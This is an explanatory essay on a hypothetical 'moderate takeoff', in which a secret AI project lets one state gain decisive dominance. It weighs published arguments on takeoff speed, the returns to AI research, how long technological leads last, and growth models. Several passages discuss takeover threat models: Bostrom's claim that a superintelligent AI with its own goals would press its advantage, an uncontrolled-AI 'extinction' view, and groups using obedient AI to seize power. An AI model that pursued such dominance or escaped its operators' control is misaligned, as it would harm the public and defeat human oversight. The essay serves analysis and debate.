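# A secret AI project and a single dominant state: the moderate takeoff scenario

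## What the scenario says

The moderate takeoff scenario is a hypothesis in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it over months or years. This happens inside a project that few people know about, perhaps a university team, a military programme or a handful of firms, and the state behind the project becomes too powerful for any other country to resist. Most of the scenario's elements, and much of its vocabulary, come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom discusses these elements as possibilities but does not predict that they will occur together.

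### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

The term AGI is troublesome partly because people use it to describe both the breadth of a system's abilities and their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but not very good. The journalist George Musser, who draws this contrast in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), found that researchers disagree widely about whether today's systems count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha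 Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies adopted the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to learn from the whole internet first.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities that psychologists already test in people, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both. The test deliberately leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how, so a system could score 100% and still be mediocre at AI research, the skill that would drive a takeoff.

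In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. The model had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. But the organisation that runs the benchmark warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

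If the scenario's takeoff begins at AGI, people who disagree about when AGI arrives will also disagree about when the takeoff begins. On Brockman's view, it has already begun.

The end of a takeoff can also be defined in different ways. Bostrom starts the takeoff when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a rich country. He ends it at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. That is much harder to reach than outperforming the best human in each field. In a takeoff that lasts two years by his definition, the machine's owner could have a system better than any human expert well before the two years are up.

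### Three speeds

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last, with an interest in how much people could do in that time. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries. Governments can try one policy, see it fail and try another, new experts can train, and countries that fear an arms race can negotiate a treaty and work out how to enforce it. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. It could be over before anyone notices, and the outcome depends on earlier preparations. At the slowest end of that range, someone might have time for one simple act, like opening the briefcase that holds the nuclear codes.

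A moderate takeoff takes months or years. People have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation, test different approaches or solve hard coordination problems. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that they cannot develop or deploy new systems (such as political arrangements, surveillance regimes or security protocols for computer networks), but that "extant systems could be applied to the new challenge".

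The rule is convincing for a takeoff of six months but less so for one of three years, because governments under wartime pressure have built very large organisations, such as the Manhattan Project, in about that time. Whether a country could set up a new inspection agency, for example, therefore depends on how long the "moderate" takeoff lasts.

Bostrom also expects turbulence, as individuals and groups "jockey to position themselves" to gain from the change. In his example, cheap digital workers flood the labour market over a few years, and laid-off workers protest, pressing governments to raise unemployment benefits or guarantee a living wage. Any relief would be brief unless its supporters could build it into permanent power structures. The upheaval might disrupt a careful response, or it might allow radical measures that would be impossible in calmer times. He thinks moderate takeoffs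 may give small groups special opportunities to gain influence out of proportion to their size.

Secrecy matters most in a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years. In a slower takeoff the news has plenty of time to get out, and in a faster one secrecy hardly matters because nobody could act on the news.

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, because the effort going into improving AI would rise sharply around human level while the difficulty of improving it might not. He concedes that history offers no precedent for so large a change at such a speed, since the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions took far longer. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, laid out the argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and did not think it held. In Grace's view, the most contested step concerns the "crossover", the point after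 which an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. The argument requires either explosive growth before that point or a crossover close to human level, and Grace found neither obvious.

### Having an advantage and using it

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top that no one can challenge. He had introduced that word earlier, and *What is a Singleton?* (2005) says that a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

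The concept of a singleton is wider than world government. It includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. A singleton could end arms races, which is one reason Bostrom gives for wanting a good one. A bad one would have no better-run neighbour to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. In the moderate takeoff scenario, the singleton is a dominant state, or a world order that such a state sets up and polices.

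The holder of a decisive advantage might choose not to use it to form a singleton. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to reach, a decisive military advantage. Some prominent intellectuals wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. Instead, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, Stalin refused, and the monopoly ended. Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations hold back. A state will not usually stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Leaders follow rules and play roles, they are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out, and conspirators have to worry about being pushed out by each other. Conquest also takes lives and money.

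He goes on to argue that a superintelligent AI with its own goals would feel few of these restraints, and concludes that a future power with superintelligence would be more likely to use its advantage. For a state run by humans, only part of that argument carries over. The cost of conquest would fall steeply if one country could disarm all the others without killing anybody, and good advice from the AI might remove some of the uncertainty. The leaders' attitude to risk, their scruples and their fear of each other would remain. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.)

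Katja Grace observed in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that all the copies of an AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because thousands of different owners might be running them for different purposes. New technologies normally end up spread among many owners in this way.

### Secret from whom, and whose project

A project can be secret in one respect and open in another. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom breaks openness down into separate dimensions, among them source code, scientific ideas, data, capabilities and goals, and a developer can be more or less open on each. Three kinds of secrecy matter for the scenario:

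- Hidden existence. Rivals and the public do not know that the project is there. This protects it from spies, saboteurs and political opponents all at once, and it gets harder as the project grows.
- Hidden abilities. Everybody knows the laboratory, but outsiders do not know what its best system can do. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had generated it. Until a company discloses something like that, rivals may not realise how far behind they are.
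- Hidden methods. Outsiders can see what the system does but not how to build one. This slows down copying. It does nothing to stop rivals from taking fright.

Bostrom expects that once intelligence agencies took the prospect of a takeoff seriously, they would watch the most promising private projects, and the host state could then nationalise them or shut them down. A firm's project might therefore be secret from foreign governments but well known to its own. The scenario requires the state to know about the project, because otherwise it could not use it.

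Of the candidate groups, academics look the weakest today. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research needed only a personal computer, and that a small team might make the last breakthrough if most earlier work was public. By 2026, according to Musser, the pursuit of AGI had steered trillions of dollars of investment. A university team might still come up with the key idea, but it would probably need a company's or a government's computers to exploit it.

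A military programme is already under state control and used to keeping secrets, but it would first have to get ahead of the firms. The firms already have the models, but secrecy is harder for them because they have customers, and their researchers like to publish and take ideas with them when they change employers.

The people who build the system need not be the people who control it. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, which scientists and engineers built but the US military controlled. The phrase "a few firms" can therefore describe who builds the system even when a government controls it.

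### The chain of claims

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published view to this scenario, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI that automates AI research gives the front-runner a lead nobody can overcome, which it turns into a decisive strategic advantage and uses to neutralise its opponents. That race could take place in full view, but the scenario adds a hidden project and the question of how a state gets hold of it. The scenario makes six claims, and different evidence bears on each.

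1. The takeoff takes months or years. Models of how AI research feeds on itself bear on this, and so do measurements of the current pace of progress. Both have to extrapolate past human level.
2. One project leads. Here the evidence is observation of today's developers, with the drawback that public test results miss whatever the developers have not released.
3. The lead survives. Models of how technology spreads are relevant, along with the historical gaps between inventors and imitators. For a moderate takeoff, Bostrom thinks it "could easily go either way" whether a second project takes off at the same time.
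4. Secrecy holds long enough. Past secret programmes are one guide. Another is what outsiders can detect today from hiring, leaks, chip purchases and electricity use.
5. A state controls the project. This is a matter for legal and political analysis: who can nationalise a firm, and whose orders the staff would follow.
6. The lead converts into economic or military dominance. Growth models bear on the economic half and the theory of nuclear deterrence on the military half, while labour data can show who inside the country gains. Written scenarios and strategy games show how informed people think the pieces might fit together, and tell us little about how probable the result is.

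All six depend on the assumption that the operators can control what they have built. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance view with two rival doctrines. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely accept the AI's speed and power but deny that anybody will control it. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one country a military technology that beats all the others.

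The six claims are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities does not reliably give the chance that all six hold. If each has a 50% chance taken alone, multiplying gives about 1.6%, which looks like a refutation, but the true chance could be anything from zero to 50%.

To illustrate with two of the claims and invented numbers, suppose the takeoff is equally likely to last six months or three years, and the lead and the secrecy each have an 80% chance of surviving a short takeoff and a 20% chance of surviving a long one. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying gives 25%. But the chance that both survive is actually 34%, even if nothing else connects them, because a short takeoff helps both. It is sounder to estimate how likely each claim is given that the earlier ones have come true.

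Several of the connections make the scenario more likely. Bostrom notes that a leader far enough ahead might be able to stop its own leaks and sabotage its competitors, which would help it keep its lead. State control can also make dominance much easier to reach. In a guest note to Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and thought such a jump unlikely. This is a strong objection to a lone laboratory taking over, but a weaker one to a state with a quarter of the world's output doing so. Such a state would match the rest of the world combined if its productivity tripled while everyone else's stayed the same.

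Other connections between parts of the scenario make it less likely. Nationalising a well-known firm alerts foreign intelligence services that something is going on. Secrecy also makes economic dominance harder to achieve, because a country grows rich from AI by using it in offices and factories, where people can see what it does. Military use is easier to hide, at least until the state wants to threaten another country with its AI.

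## Models of how long a technological lead lasts

### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom describes a takeoff with a single equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so any forecast based on it depends on how the two quantities change around human level.

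Reaching the crossover, when the system takes over most of the work of improving itself, is not enough for an explosion. Suppose that outside researchers supply a fixed amount of effort and the AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI improves at a nearly steady pace long before the crossover, and its growth is exponential long after. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the pace settles to a constant after the crossover and there is no explosion. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be faster than exponential.

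Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A project can buy more hardware, the AI can read everything people have written, and an otherwise finished system may lack only a single insight. Grace replied that a project would probably use up the cheap hardware and the text on its way to human level, since exploiting them doesn't require a human-level mind. Her argument has since held for text, as language models learned from much of the internet while still well below human level.

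The ten steps of Grace's reconstruction in *Superintelligence 6* run as follows:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Optimization power will rise at that point, because success attracts money and talent.
4. The ratio of the two will stay high for a while before the crossover.
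5. Either a high ratio produces explosive growth even before the crossover, or the crossover is close.
6. So AI will get from human level to the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster along with the AI's own ability.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. So AI will get from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
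10. So the whole passage will probably take minutes to years.

Grace uses Google to illustrate step 5, the contested one. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, its own staff might spend only 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so the company would save 0.05% of its time and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google would have to supply most of what its employees need to do their work. Many projects attract money and talent without getting close to that point.

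Extra money may not speed up progress much. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but Grace found surprisingly little sign of this in the curves of technical progress. This is only one case, and Grace did not examine it closely, but it counts against treating effort and progress as interchangeable.

Bostrom argues that whether one project ends up alone at the top depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lag between the leader and the runner-up. In Katja Grace's summary of his historical examples, the lag ranged from a few months to a few years. A takeoff of a few days would be over before the runner-up had begun its own, while one of several decades would give many projects time to catch up. A moderate takeoff lasts about as long as the typical lag, so Bostrom leaves that case undecided.

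The leader could still win if the runner-up started before the leader had finished. Suppose the runner-up is three months behind on the same path. The leader's system is then about 19% more capable if AI doubles in ability every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. How quickly AI improves during the takeoff therefore matters as much as how far apart the projects start.

### Returns to software research

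Recalcitrance is hard to measure, so later researchers have looked for something they can estimate from data. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed.

Their toy model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in six weeks, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. In the model, efficiency then becomes infinite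 eight months after the start. Nobody expects that to happen, but the model might hold for much of the growth before that point.

The measure that separates the two cases is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If r is above 1, doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson assume for illustration that the first doubling takes a month, and on that assumption the formula gives these times for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement:

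| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months |

The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It used the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these studies missed, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips grew along with the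 number of researchers in all the historical data, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips for experiments.

The last two adjustments are judgements that matter a great deal. The final range in the table runs from 85 years to three months, which includes both slow and moderate takeoffs. A fizzle could also be fast at first. With r at 0.7, AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson estimate was very roughly equal to the overall pace of progress when they wrote. In practice, developers would also keep adding chips, so the real pace would probably be higher.

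*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of the Epoch work. It concludes that returns may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, that the evidence is inconclusive, and that preparing for the possibility would be wise. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more critical, arguing that the estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. More data of the same kind would not help much with the main problem, which is that it is very hard to tell how much progress researchers and chips each produce as long as both increase together.

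### How long each round takes

AI improves in steps, because each generation helps to build the next and that takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this interval the generation time and shows that it changes what the models can produce.

Economists usually model the growth of AI's ability, A, as A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra output comes from adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ is larger than β (equivalently, r > 1), A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains per round.

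Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Similarly, the doublings in the toy model with the research papers can keep getting shorter only if the AIs can design, train and test their successors in less and less time.

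Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but that kind of improvement soon runs out if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. He therefore expects that growth in an explosion would speed up while AI took over the research and shortened the generations, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some ceiling.

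A project six months behind is one generation behind if a generation takes six months, and six generations behind if it takes one month. If each generation is 50% better than the last, the leader's system is 1.5 times as good in the first case and about 11 times as good in the second. Ord notes that AI improving AI would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In his final phase, however, the leader slows down, and the runner-up closes the gap if both projects are heading for the same ceiling. The leader then has limited time to turn its advantage into something more permanent.

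Measurements taken early in a takeoff would not show which path AI was on. Ord gives the example of monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20%, then 30%. On the standard economic model, this looks like growth that will reach infinity at a fixed date. If the rate kept rising in the same steps, A would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Whether an explosion happens depends on the whole path ahead, and a few months of data cover only a small part of it.

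A lead can be valuable even without an explosive takeoff. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, a developer would make ten years of progress at the human pace every year, so a six-month lead would be worth five years at that pace. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that one is credible.

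### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his objections is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to the resources put into it. A *Summary* of his paper gives the example of transistors, whose number on a chip rose 33-millionfold in 50 years without making computers 33 million times more intelligent.

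Thorstad also criticises others' arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in design ability can produce much better designs. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person but helped to give the world computers, whereas the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation at one level of ability, and does not show whether the next step up would bring a similar gain. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he also objects that many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly but give no evidence that it will, and that others only restate the hypothesis, such as the suggestion that the world may be one software insight away from an explosion.

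I find the complaint about Bostrom fair, and Grace's reading of the same chapter supports it.

The objection about transistors is weaker against Eth and Davidson, because they count software as having doubled when it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers would. Ord remarks that such models describe a labour explosion and leave out the growth of intelligence itself. A state might end up with millions of tireless researchers who are no cleverer than human experts, but that could still give it a large technological lead.

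Other philosophers have defended a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, argues on philosophical and empirical grounds that the sceptics have been too dismissive. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities in a short time, and by enough to matter for safety. A takeoff of months or years fits that conclusion more easily than one of hours.

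### Leads in ideas and leads in years

Even without an intelligence explosion, one project might get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumed the scenario his opponents preferred, in which many projects grow side by side and the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

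He begins by claiming that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with all its aircraft and tanks. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when everything moves 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when everything moves 100 times faster.

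The comparison makes AI projects look stronger than they would be. Germany in 1939 had factories, trained soldiers and stocks of weapons. A company 30 years ahead in one technology would have none of these, and would need either time to build them or the support of a state that already had them.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which critics had said was necessary. In the model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them. The leader uses its own secrets and everything that others publish, so it can have access to more ideas than anybody else while making only a small share of the discoveries. He expected leaks and successful spying to increase much less than the pace of research, and investors to tolerate several years of losses.

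In his illustration, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he says none of his commenters had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. A project with 100 ideas that its rivals lack is three years ahead if the rivals find 33 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if they find 330.

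He compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway slip road three seconds apart. If both accelerate at three metres per second squared, the first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later, but the second still reaches every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, when each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between them grows while the time lag stays the same.

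Now suppose that 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which stands for public research. The first car gains a little more distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

The same calculation can be done by counting ideas. Suppose the rivals' pace doubles every year, rising from 33 ideas a year to 330 in a little over three years. They gain about 430 ideas in that time, and the leader gets all of those too. If one in ten of the leader's new ideas is its own secret, its stock of secret ideas grows from 100 to about 150. At the rivals' faster pace, its lead falls from three years to just over five months.

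This would not matter if the lead needed for dominance shrank just as fast. Kokotajlo conjectures that it shrinks in proportion to the pace of progress, from 30 years to three years when progress is ten times faster. But if the leader's hoard stays at 100 ideas, its actual lead also shrinks, from three years to less than four months. It has a tenth of the required lead in both cases, so faster progress alone brings it no closer to dominance.

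To get there, the leader would need its hoard of secret ideas to grow about as fast as the general pace of discovery. This would happen if it found all its ideas itself, because it would still be three years ahead when a three-year lead became enough. Kokotajlo thinks a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. In the example above, a 30% share would give the company only about 280 secret ideas, or ten months' lead. His estimate might still be right if the hoard sped up the company's research, because the company's share of the research would then rise during the takeoff.

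There is no good evidence that the required lead shrinks in proportion. When a commenter suggested that dominance depends on ideas rather than time, Kokotajlo agreed that there was probably a better model than his and said it would be good to find data. A lead of four months may be too short to use, because factories and weapons take time to build even if the designs arrive quickly. But governments, spies and rival armies may also be slow to adapt. Kokotajlo thinks this slowness makes dominance more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, though he is not sure that it outweighs the automatic shortening of the lead.

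### Can one project outrun the world?

Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years in AI research, doubts that large leads arise in the first place. Katja Grace quotes him as saying that he never saw the choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) make a huge difference among reasonable options. Getting many details right mattered more. His experience ended in the 1990s, and the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has since proved very important. But Google published it and other companies built on it, so it did not give Google a monopoly.

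Paul Christiano objects that a small group will tend to sell or lease its inventions, because an invention earns more when more people use it. Grace gives the example of writing, whose lone inventor would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power. In wartime people have more reason to hoard technology, but Christiano expects allies to share it until only a handful of factions are left.

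In the discussion that followed his guest note, Christiano added that even a 10,000-fold gain in productivity would give a team with a billion-dollar budget only a modest fraction of world output. That would be $10 trillion, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. A 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. A project that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion, but that is still a large gain to achieve before anyone else catches up.

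One reply is that a project able to overpower the major armies would not have to outproduce the whole economy. Christiano doubts that AI is better suited to war than to production, since war also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thinks a state is more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company is to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

Kokotajlo imagines a different route, in which a small organisation captures a large one. A company would use advanced AI to gain control of the United States government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, rather than fight it. If this worked, the company would not need a 10,000-fold gain, because it would have the resources of a state.

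Christiano himself suggests a third possibility, that the relative value of different resources could change suddenly. AI research might go from a small part of the economy to the largest part. If that happened quickly and unexpectedly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. He considers this unlikely, and thinks clearer communication about AI would make it even less likely. Investors who saw the change coming would bid up the price of AI companies, and rivals would build their own.

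Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less and less time as progress accelerated. A state can also fund a secret project by taxing companies that sell their inventions. A company that hoards its inventions gives up sales, and in a fast-growing economy it could soon fall behind competitors that sell theirs and reinvest the profits.

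Other countries could respond by pooling their research. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends so much on a few exceptional people talking face to face. The coalition would also have to keep the leader from learning of its discoveries and adding them to its own, which is difficult for a large group of countries with many laboratories. Cooperation would be easier if chips turned out to be the most important ingredient, because allies can pool and withhold them without sharing any secrets.

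## Growth models of one country outgrowing the rest

A state could become dominant without fighting anyone if its economy grew much larger than all the others combined. Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), setting aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. His main argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time.

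### Why accelerating growth widens the gap

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and exponential growth preserves their relative sizes if they grow at the same rate. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change what a country can buy with its output. At present a country can use its savings to build more machines but not to add workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines could do both mental and manual work, output could buy labour too, which would produce more output. Some of that output would pay for research, which would make each round of investment more productive than the last, so the growth rate would keep rising.

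Davidson illustrates the result with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The equation follows from the rule that an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose two countries produce $30 trillion and $20 trillion a year, and k is 0.001 per trillion dollars per year. The larger economy starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. After 30 years they produce $300 trillion and $50 trillion a year, so the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%. After 33 years its share is about 98%. Four months later its output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only be a guide to the years before that.

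The smaller country is on the same path as the larger one, but 16 years and eight months behind. As with Kokotajlo's two cars on the slip road, the gap in time stays constant while the gap in distance grows. How far ahead the leader ends up depends on how much an economy grows during the lag. In one of Davidson's examples, a country whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both countries' growth speeds up and then settles at a constant rate, a 14-year lead is worth this much:

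| Growth rate both countries settle at | Leader's output compared with the follower's | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10% | 3.8 times | 79% |
| 30% | 39 times | 98% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 128 times | 99% |

The argument therefore requires very fast growth, but not growth towards infinity. A leader would also outgrow the others on the kind of path Ord describes, where growth keeps speeding up but output stays finite.

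A lead of a few months in AI would not by itself put a country's economy far ahead. If an economy doubled every year, a six-month head start would make it only 41% larger than a follower on the same path. Economic dominance would probably arrive some years after a moderate takeoff ended, unless factories could multiply within weeks, which Davidson thinks may eventually be possible.

### Trade and the need for half the world's output

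The equation treats each country as a closed economy. Real countries trade, and Davidson accepts that this makes the trading bloc the relevant unit. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, they would form a bloc with about 75%. With the same k as before and initial world output of $100 trillion, the bloc's output would reach $750 trillion after 12 years while US output would reach only $36 trillion, less than 5% of the world total.

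A country with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them, or use the threat of doing so to get trade deals that preserved its lead. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach this point through its lead in AI. He compares it with Britain, whose share of world output he says rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio also rose eightfold, the United States would have a little over 70% of world output.

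However, the footnote behind this comparison covers the years from 1500 to 1900, when Britain's share rose from 1% to 8%. More than half of that period came before the Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760. If Britain's share had already tripled by then, to take an illustrative figure, industrialisation would account for a factor of about 2.7, and the same calculation would give the United States 47%, just short of the half it needs. Britain never came close to half. Its rise is evidence that an early industrialiser can greatly increase its share, but the 70% figure has little support.

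A group of allies could pass the threshold without any such rise. In Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, the United Kingdom 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they have 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if any member stayed out.

### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and on TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them. A country that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what these companies know.

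Davidson replies that this might be worth accepting. If the United States had more than half of world output and stopped trading, and output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the country would still have more than half and still be on course to outgrow the rest. If economies were doubling every year or faster, it would make up the loss quickly. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

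The weak point is the assumption that every country loses the same fraction of its output. If the United States produced 60% of world output, and its output fell to a third of its former level while other countries' fell only to two-thirds, its share would drop to 43%. An economy run by AI needs many chips, so a leader that lost its chip suppliers could easily lose more than its rivals. It would do better to decouple slowly, or to keep the countries with the crucial factories on its side.

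### Copying

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to discover new technologies, while those behind it can copy them, which is partly how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States during the 20th century. In AI, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also learn from products they are able to buy, by training their own model on another model's answers or by taking a robot apart.

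He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. AI provides mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and people who can work with their hands. Most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

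A sale like this makes both countries richer while reducing the American share of future output. A government that wanted dominance would have to block many deals that were good for its own citizens. Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would do this, because its companies have their own interests and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He thinks it more likely that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or that the United States and its allies would extend their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

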